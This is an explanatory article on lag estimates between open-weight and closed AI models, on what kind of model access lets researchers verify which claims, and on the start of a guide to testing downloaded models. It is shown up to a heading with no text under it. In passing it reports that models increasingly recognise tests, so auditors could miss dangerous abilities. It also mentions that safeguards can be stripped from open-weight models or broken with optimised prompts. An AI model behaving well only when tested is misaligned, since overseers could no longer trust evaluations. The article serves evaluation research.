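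Test makers respond by removing the easy questions, which lowers scores. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt, and now uses the remaining 40 in its index. A model that solved the 30 easy problems and 12 of the others would score 60% on the full set (42 of 70) but 30% on the reduced set (12 of 40). The firm made a similar change to AA-Omniscience in October 2026, and warns on its results page that most models' scores fell because the questions had changed.

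## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and why the answers differ

In November 2026, Hugging Face estimated that the leading open-weight models were two to five months behind closed ones, based on a composite ranking called AI World, according to 凤凰网. Seven months earlier, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. Both are estimates of lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

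*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for network defenders to prepare. Hacking abilities that only closed models have today may later appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

### Counting the days

A simple way to measure lag comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*:

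1. Choose one score for all the models. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, because the tests in the firm's main index change between versions.
2. Note the day the open-weight model's weights became public.
3. Find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had the same score or a higher one.
4. Count the days between the two dates.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level earlier, and the lag at release was 64 days. When Raschka recalculated the lag on 3 December, it had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

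The 64-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot followed Anthropic. The 93-day figure is the time since a closed model was first as good as today's best open-weight model, so it grows by one every day until a better open-weight model arrives. If Kimi K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model for 60 days, this second lag would climb from 64 to 124 days and average 94.

The lag also depends on which date is used for the open model. A Korean news report, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's place in an Artificial Analysis ranking on 26 October, nine days before anyone could download the model. Counting to that day would make the lag 55 days.

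None of these counts predicts how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed model, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. No open-weight model had reached that score, so nobody could yet measure the delay.

Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. Suppose closed model A comes out on 1 January, a much better closed model B on 1 April, and an open-weight model on 1 July. If the open-weight model scores the same as A, Raschka's rule gives a lag of six months. If it scores one point more, B becomes the first closed model to match it, and the lag falls to three months.

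Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allows for uncertainty in benchmark scores when it estimates the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, Epoch redrew its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated its index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open-weight model's original score to be higher.

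So Epoch's headline figure favors open-weight models when scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 153.7. The stricter rule puts Kimi behind GPT-5.2, but the looser rule may count them as level because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap widely. Epoch also measures the lag from a later point than Raschka does, when closed models move clearly past the open-weight model's level. In the example above, Epoch's method would give a lag of three months in both cases.

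### The estimates side by side

Other estimates cover particular skills or models. Epoch published a separate estimate for cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI tested a second Chinese model, from Zhipu (Z.ai), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. An analysis on an online forum compared results on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

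| Lag | Published | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Who tested or calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Raschka, from Artificial Analysis' scores |
| 2 to 5 months | November 2026 | Leading open models | General ability | Hugging Face, from the AI World ranking |
| 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | Barry, for Epoch AI |
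| About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task | Mozilla, from METR's data |
| 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | AISI |
| About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | CAISI |
| 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | May 2026 | The best on each day | General ability | Epoch AI |
| About 8 months | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | CAISI |
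| About 2 months | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | CAISI, from DeepSeek's own figures |
| 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | 2026 | Leading open models | 17 benchmarks | Forum analysis |

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a pre-set suite of nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it used item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

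chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. Models given different sets of tests can share one scale as long as the sets overlap enough.

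The results are easiest to understand as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1, 75% means odds of 3, and 90% means odds of 9. When two models attempt the same task, the task's difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their abilities.

On CAISI's scale every 200 points triples the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260, a gap of 460. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore

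3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5 times DeepSeek's.

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which gives GPT-5.5 a 12.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 93%, chance of solving it. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes a slightly different scale, on which the odds increase tenfold for every 400 points. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's, and its chance still rounds to 93%. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the ratings has a margin of about 40 points, and the multiple of 12.5 could be as low as 10 or as high as 16.

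The 93% applies to a single task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, not to a whole test on which it scores about 50%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. One reason for the smaller gap is that tests contain tasks that are very easy or very hard for both models. If DeepSeek had a 1% chance on a third of the tasks, 50% on another third and 99% on the rest, it would average 50%. Multiplying its odds by 12.5 would raise those chances to 11%, 93% and nearly 100%, for an average of only 68%.

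A single ability number also hides each model's strengths. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has 999 points, so by the formula its odds of success should be about three times DeepSeek's on every task. But DeepSeek scored higher than Opus on all three mathematics tests.

To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The result depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each field equal weight and divided that weight equally among the field's tests. Of DeepSeek's nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, gets a fifth of the weight, as does the only cybersecurity test. PortBench, one of two software tests, gets a tenth. Together these three tests make up half the weight, and DeepSeek was far behind GPT-5.5 on all of them. The three mathematics tests, where it was nearly level,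 share a fifth. Another tester could reasonably choose different weights and get a shorter lag from the same answers.

### Private questions and repeatable tests

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likened the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and recommended building an American alternative. Two of CAISI's nine tests use private questions, and CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench. Outsiders can't check whether PortBench's tasks are fair or whether CAISI marked the answers correctly. A sceptic can therefore choose between DeepSeek's figure of two months, which rests on tests DeepSeek selected, and CAISI's figure of eight, which rests partly on tests nobody else can see.

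When a test's questions are public, anyone can repeat the test and look for mistakes, but models may have seen the questions in training. Keeping the questions private makes high scores better evidence of ability, but readers then have to trust whoever runs the test.

One reply to the objection is that CAISI also found a large gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that it built from a university's training site and describes as public. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and DeepSeek solved an estimated 32%. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of the set, but others can run the rest. Another reply is that the private ARC-AGI-2 questions come from ARC Prize, which has no obvious reason to favour the US government's view. A badly installed model is also an unlikely cause of the gap, since CAISI's GPQA Diamond score for DeepSeek matched DeepSeek's own.

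The government doesn't clearly benefit from a long lag either. A long lag makes American companies look good, but a short one strengthens the case for acting against Chinese models. The House committee lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses adopt Chinese models. CAISI's July estimate of the lag for GLM-5.2 was also shorter than its estimate for DeepSeek.

Other testers agree with parts of CAISI's results. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI reached the same conclusion about the model's overall cybersecurity skills. The two institutes work together and jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers would be. But the forum analysis, which has no tie to either government,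 also found a lag about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Epoch AI cites evidence for the same pattern and suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

These results support the view that public tests understate the lag. They don't establish eight months as the right figure, partly because private tests tend to cover different skills. In the forum analysis, all three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so a weakness at reasoning would look the same as the effect of unseen questions. Software engineering allows a closer comparison. Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench. But PortBench involves rewriting a whole program in another language, which is a different task from fixing a reported fault, as in SWE-bench Verified.

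Private questions can also favour closed models. A tester normally has to send the questions to a closed model's developer to get answers, whereas an open-weight model can run on the tester's own machines. CAISI calls the ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it. If a closed developer trained on such questions, the lag would look longer than it is. When testers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, faults in the host's setup can lower the model's scores. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controlled.

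### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. In assessments made at the same time, one tester found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Epoch found a shorter lag overall (four months) than in cybersecurity (six to seven), but it published those results almost five months apart, and the leading models had changed in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. On some tasks there is no lag. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered a website-coding ranking in first place, based on votes by developers who don't know which model wrote what. On professional office work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a similar rating scale, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons if the scale follows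 the usual chess convention.

The lag also varies between tests within cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range of four to seven. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

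A tester can also change the set of tests between reports. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek and six for GLM-5.2, an apparent gain of two months for Chinese developers on American ones between April and June. Some of that gain probably comes from a change of tests, because CAISI's analysis for GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weak points. On seven of the eight tests that CAISI lists for both models, their scores are within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2's only clear lead was on the hacking challenges, with 39% against DeepSeek's estimated 32%. Although the scores were so similar, CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

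The answer also depends on which models count. The leading American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI's eight-month figure measures the lag between Chinese and American models. This usually gives a similar result to comparing open-weight and closed models, because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The results can differ, however, because Alibaba has released some of its Qwen models only through a programming interface, and an American open-weight model can't shorten a lag between the two countries.

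Estimates of the trend also conflict. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. The forum analysis also found that the lag had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each new one. In the second era, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first closed model trained to reason at length. In the third, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5.

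Those figures measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era. Because the best closed models keep improving in the meantime, that time can fall while the gap to the current best stays the same or grows. The trend is also based on only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose different models and benchmarks for each. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

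The way models are tested accounts for some of the differences. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Zhipu recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. For tasks with many steps, CAISI gives every model the same simple agent software and a fixed token budget, which may suit some models better than others. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and so probably underestimated them slightly. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't use the models that way, so open-weight models may trail the closed models available to the public by less than the report suggests.

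Every estimate leaves out unreleased models, as both Raschka and Epoch warn. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. If Fable 5.1 was also ready 114 days before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 178 days after Anthropic had a model at that level, instead of 64. Moonshot presumably had its model for some time before release too, which would offset part of the difference.

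## Which claims can be checked with which kind of access

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones leave out unreleased models because outsiders can't run them. But outsiders can still check some claims about an unreleased model, such as a claim that it proved a theorem. Even people who have downloaded a model's weights can't check some other claims about it.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research claims by whether a closed or an open-weight model can support them. The paper uses "closed model" to mean a product that takes in text and returns text, with everything in between hidden. The table follows the paper's sorting and gives an example of each claim.

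| Kind of claim | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: a system did something at least once | A chatbot wrote out most of a novel | Yes | Yes |
| A solution that others can check | A proof of a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: how a model behaves on some kind of input | A model answers 90% of a set of science questions correctly | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
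| Comparison of models | Model A is better at programming than model B | Only if outsiders can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explanation of behaviour, from outputs | A model is better at grammar because it is larger | Only if outsiders also get missing information, such as token probabilities | Yes |
| Study of internals | A certain group of weights stores a certain fact | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

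Each "only if" condition could be met in principle, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that keeps versions fixed and available with assurances outsiders can trust. They also see no reliable way to separate a closed model from the system around it. By this standard, most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are shaky, because they compare downloaded models with closed ones. CAISI avoided part of this problem by running tests with some safeguards switched off.

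The standard is stricter than many readers need. Someone choosing a product this week can use a score that a tester measured last week, whatever software produced it. The score is much weaker evidence of how the product will perform next year, or of why it did well.

### Proofs

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns certain rules for moving the points of a space with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule must keep some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, within itself. The paper constructs a rule that doesn't. According to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026), an internal research model found the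 proof on 14 November.

Readers can check the result without that model because Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a computer language in which a program accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild from the published files, in which three separate checking programs accepted the proof. The site then removed a condition without which the theorem would be false, and the altered version failed, as it should. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat this work without having to trust the site.

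Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Anthropic acknowledges this in its files, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that the files list some differences, including a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself traced the formal statement back to its definitions and found that it matches the original problem.

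Comparing a machine-checked statement with the theorem its paper claims can reveal faults. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42% of the manuscripts came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reported that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of errors.

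No one can verify from a proof that a model found it without human input, because the Lean file would be the same whether the model worked alone or a mathematician supplied the main idea. Anthropic's paper gives some history, which outsiders have to take on trust. Claude read a construction from a related OpenAI result nine days before it had the proof, and Anthropic's researchers later helped improve the writing.

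Published prompts can partly show how much people steered a model. In July 2026 Anthropic released prompts from its work on finding flaws in cryptographic schemes. Willison quotes several, including a researcher's remark that the models "need a good amount of prompting" because they tend to think the problem is impossible. Others include instructions for the model not to change its target. A reader who saw only the finished attack wouldn't know about this steering. But a company can choose which prompts to publish, and outsiders can't rerun them without the model.

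A proof also doesn't show how often the model failed. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 in the release, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Outsiders can check the 234 solutions, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the number of attempts. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to publish the number of comparable problems their models failed to solve, along with the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for each result. OpenAI's October release gave prompts for only ten of its proofs.

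### Changing versions

To check most other claims, outsiders have to run the model and know which version they are running. Knowing the version can be hard with a closed model, a difficulty Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. The developer can change the model without changing its name, and sometimes without announcing it. Even the name GPT-4o covered three dated versions, and the default could change from one to another. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people may get different behaviour on the same day.

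When a developer withdraws a version of a model, nobody can repeat the research on it. OpenAI has already withdrawn the GPT-3.5 versions used in a well-known study of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Researchers can record the version they used and the date, but this mainly helps later readers know when not to expect the same result.

Downloaded weights solve the versioning problem for anyone who keeps a copy. Many researchers instead pay a hosting company to run the model, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Michaelov and colleagues write that such services also solve the problem, but a recent study suggests that they do so only if the researcher is careful.

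*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested what four models knew about AI policy, research and public attitudes in 227 countries. Hung chose open-weight models so that others could repeat the work on the same weights, but collected all 35,880 answers through hosted services. Some early questions to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went to a host that stored each weight in eight bits, and the rest went through a different service. Hung reached Mistral's model through an address ending in "latest", which leads to the current version. Some questions for Alibaba's Qwen3 went to an address labelled "Instruct-2507". Hung says this address served the same weights as the main one, but Alibaba released Instruct-2507 as an update in July 2025, so some of the "Qwen3" answers probably came from different weights.

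This may not have changed Hung's results much. He disclosed the switches, and someone repeating the study could download one exact version of each model. But public weights alone don't make a study repeatable.

### Which component caused the behaviour

Michaelov and colleagues use "credit assignment problem" to mean the difficulty of telling which layer of a product produced an answer. If a chatbot multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly, for example, the language model may have worked out the answer, or it may have passed the numbers to a calculator.

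Some of these layers are hard to notice. Most companies with closed products don't disclose how their software chooses each token from the model's probabilities, and most keep their system prompts secret. Even outsiders who control some settings through a programming interface may not get the same answer to the same request every time.

With the weights, a researcher can run the language model alone, then add a calculator or a system prompt to see what changes. With a closed model, a tester can still evaluate the product as a whole and draw conclusions about that product. Such a test may provide good support for the claim "this chatbot answered 90% of the questions" but not for the claim "this language model knows the answers."

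Hundreds of millions of people talk to closed chatbots, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally study the systems people use. In a study of whether a popular app gives teenagers bad advice, for example, a downloaded model with no system prompt, filters or search would be a poor substitute for the app.

### Missing token probabilities

A closed chatbot returns the text it produced but not the probabilities of other text it might have produced, which contain much of the useful information. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned something about the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is neither.

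Suppose a model gives "clothes" a probability of 60%, "leaves" 0.5% and "water" 0.0005%. Someone with the weights can read off all three numbers at once and see that "leaves" is a thousand times as likely as "water". Someone who can only collect the model's answers would see "leaves" about once in 200 tries and "water" about once in 200,000.

Asking a model for its probabilities is not a reliable substitute for reading them directly. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure of a diagnosis, that figure is generated text and may not match the probability the model gave to the diagnosis. Asking which of two sentences is grammatical, instead of comparing their probabilities, also changes the test, because the model must understand a question about grammar. That favours larger models with more training in answering questions, so it may make closed models look better than they are.

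Some providers of closed models return probabilities for the tokens their model produced. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both early models, for which researchers can get the probability of any token they choose. They also know of no closed model whose internal calculations researchers can see.

### How much of a book a model has memorized

Token probabilities allow a direct test of whether language models store copies of books, which is disputed in dozens of lawsuits. Authors suing AI companies say the models do, and the companies answer that the models contain only statistical patterns. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books they could reproduce word for word.

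They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book and gave the model the first 50. They then calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the book's next token, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the token after that, given the first, and so on. The researchers feed the model the whole passage and get all 50 probabilities from a single run, without the model having to generate any text.

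Multiplying 50 numbers below one usually gives a tiny result. The table shows what happens if every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Tries needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than one in a quadrillion | over a quadrillion |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 190 |
| 99% | 60.5% | fewer than 2 |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted, and therefore memorized, if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it word for word. A model that merely writes good English will almost never reach that threshold, because ordinary prose offers several reasonable next words at many points. An early Llama model with 30 billion weights had a 35.2% chance, or about one in three, of producing the exact words of one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*.

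To cover a whole book, they moved the starting point forward ten characters at a time and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages. Finding passages at the 0.1% threshold by collecting answers would take about 1,000 tries for each starting point, or 27 million in all, compared with 27,000 runs using the weights.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. In a further test, Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book.

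This result contradicts the claim that models store only general patterns, though the results for most other books are also evidence against the claim that models are giant copying machines. The differences between books make it harder for authors to sue as one group, since a model may have memorized one member's book and not another's. The 0.1% threshold is a scientific one, and a court might care more about how easily an ordinary user could obtain the text. The method detects only exact wording, so a low score doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the book or that it can't retell the plot.

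Outsiders can find memorized books in closed models too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting four whole books nearly verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including the same two. This is enough to establish an existence claim, that the product could reproduce those books. A failed attempt on a fifth book would have been hard to interpret, because the model might not have memorized the book or a filter might have blocked the output. Cooper and colleagues could measure low probabilities as well as high ones, so they could compare books and models.

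### Tracing an output to the training data

A researcher with access to a model's weights can show that it has memorized a passage, but not which document the passage came from. A passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, could have come from any of the many copies and quotations online. The researcher needs the training data to trace an output to possible sources.

In 2025, Ai2, the maker of the fully open Olmo models, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them. If Olmo gives the wrong date for a battle, a user may find a web page in the training data with the same wrong date.

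A match of this kind suggests where the model may have learned the date but doesn't prove it. The model may have learned it from other pages that worded it differently, and common phrases match many documents that had no special influence. To find out whether a document caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes less computation with Olmo's saved checkpoints, because researchers can restart training partway through instead of from the beginning.

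Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that used more than the weights. In one, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Wu and colleagues' test of Qwen, which checked for exact wording, could easily miss such paraphrases. Another group compared a model's self-reported knowledge cutoff date with the information the model relies on.

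Ai2 says that a fully open model was essential to every study on its list. It has an interest in saying so, and researchers can partly answer some of these questions with less access. For example, anyone can ask a closed chatbot about recent events to estimate where its knowledge ends. But without access to the training data, they can't tell whether an event the chatbot doesn't know about was missing from the data or was there but not learned.

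Tracing works only on models whose data is public, and a match in Olmo's data reveals nothing certain about ChatGPT's sources.

### Whether questioning a model is enough for an audit

In the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss too much. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break a model's safeguards, instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. They also wanted auditors to see documents, including the training methods, the data and the results of the company's own tests, so that auditors know where to look. They proposed technical, physical and legal protections to stop the weights from leaking,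 and asked auditors to state what access they had.

Outsiders are best placed to test claims that something never happens. One harmful answer disproves "this model never helps with poisons", and finding it takes only a chat window. A run of harmless answers proves much less. If 1,000 questions drawn at random from some set produce no harmful answer, the true rate across that set could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence (0.997^1000 is about 0.05). At a million such questions a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation also doesn't cover someone who deliberately searches for a wording that gets a harmful answer.

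Later evidence has strengthened the argument. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can mislead an auditor who sees only its answers, however many the auditor collects. Casper is one of the report's writers, so it is not fully independent support, but more than 100 experts contributed to it.

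Michaelov and colleagues, writing about research rather than audits, reach a similar conclusion, but they say a closed product is enough for some work, such as documenting harm, where a single example can matter immediately. Their argument also shows that auditors can't tell from the weights alone whether the public is safe. A company's filters and system prompt are not in the weights, so auditors have to test the finished product too.

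### What open weights leave unanswered

Someone with the weights can see every number in the model and every step of its calculation. That doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer, because no single weight stands for "be polite" or "Paris is in France", and an answer may depend on billions of weights together. Researchers can change parts of the calculation and see how the output changes, which sometimes identifies the parts a behaviour depends on. Researchers without the hardware can do some of this through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US service that gives free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. It has a European counterpart.

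To explain how a model came to have those parts, researchers have to study its training. Michaelov and colleagues say that research on the role of training data often requires some combination of the data, checkpoints and other records. Their table slightly overstates what open weights allow, since it counts them as enough for explaining behaviour from outputs, and many such explanations refer to the training data. To test whether training on more computer code makes a model reason better, researchers need models that differ in the amount of code and little else. Ideally, they would train each one several times from different random starting weights, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

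Open weights let others repeat a test, but they don't fix a badly designed one. Anyone could download the four models Hung tested, ask the same questions and score the answers with his rules. A program uses those rules to sort every answer into one of five categories, such as accurate, fabricated or an honest refusal, and no person labels any of the answers. If a rule misclassifies a certain phrasing, everyone who repeats the study will get the same error.

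Hung also groups his test's questions under headings such as "Safety" and "Ethics". The database he used had no dedicated measure of ethics for 2010 to 2022, so he used two results from a 2023 opinion poll, labelled "AI Benefits" and "AI Nervous", which cover about 35 countries. He describes the gap as a limitation of the available data. A model's "Ethics" score therefore depends on how well its answers match the poll results. Other researchers can use the weights to confirm that score exactly, but this doesn't make it a measure of ethics.

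## How to test a downloaded model, step by step

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can test it without asking the developer. Testing requires a computer with enough memory and some free software, and much of the work comes before asking the model the first new question. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, is a convenient model to start with because it has 27 billion weights and runs on a good home computer. According to 凤凰网, it gathered likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model.

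### Recording the exact version

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder with a history of its changes. Each change has a commit, a code that identifies the files at that point. A tester should note the repository's name, the commit and, if the repository isn't the developer's own, who made the copy.

The model's name isn't enough to identify what you're testing, because a developer can change the files around the weights. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the vLLM project, describes a test of tool calls, the structured instructions (to search the web, say) that a model writes and other software carries out. In a test of 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service. The first attempt to run the published model in vLLM, a free program for running models on servers, produced 218.

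Much of the trouble came from the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that a model reads. vLLM ignored one of the template's settings, so the text ended without the marker that opens the model's turn. The model then often continued the text instead of replying. Moonshot corrected this and another fault in its files, and valid calls rose to 1,007 without retraining. Anyone still using the earlier commit would have been testing a faulty setup under the same model name.

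### Working out the memory

The weights have to fit in the computer's memory, and the space they take is simple to calculate:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes 13.5 GB. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized copies, gives higher figures because quantized files usually keep some weights at higher precision and the computer also needs memory for the text it is working on.

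| Bits per weight | Weights alone | Memory needed, according to Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17–19 GB |
| 3 | 10.1 GB | 13–16 GB |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 11–13 GB |

A laptop with 24 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit copy. On a machine with too little memory, the software can read weights from the disk as needed, but it runs much more slowly.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each, as much as 58 such laptops can hold. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion weights as active for each token. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different weights. Almost nobody runs K3 at home, and the machine Dell lists for it is a data-centre server.

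### What quantization costs

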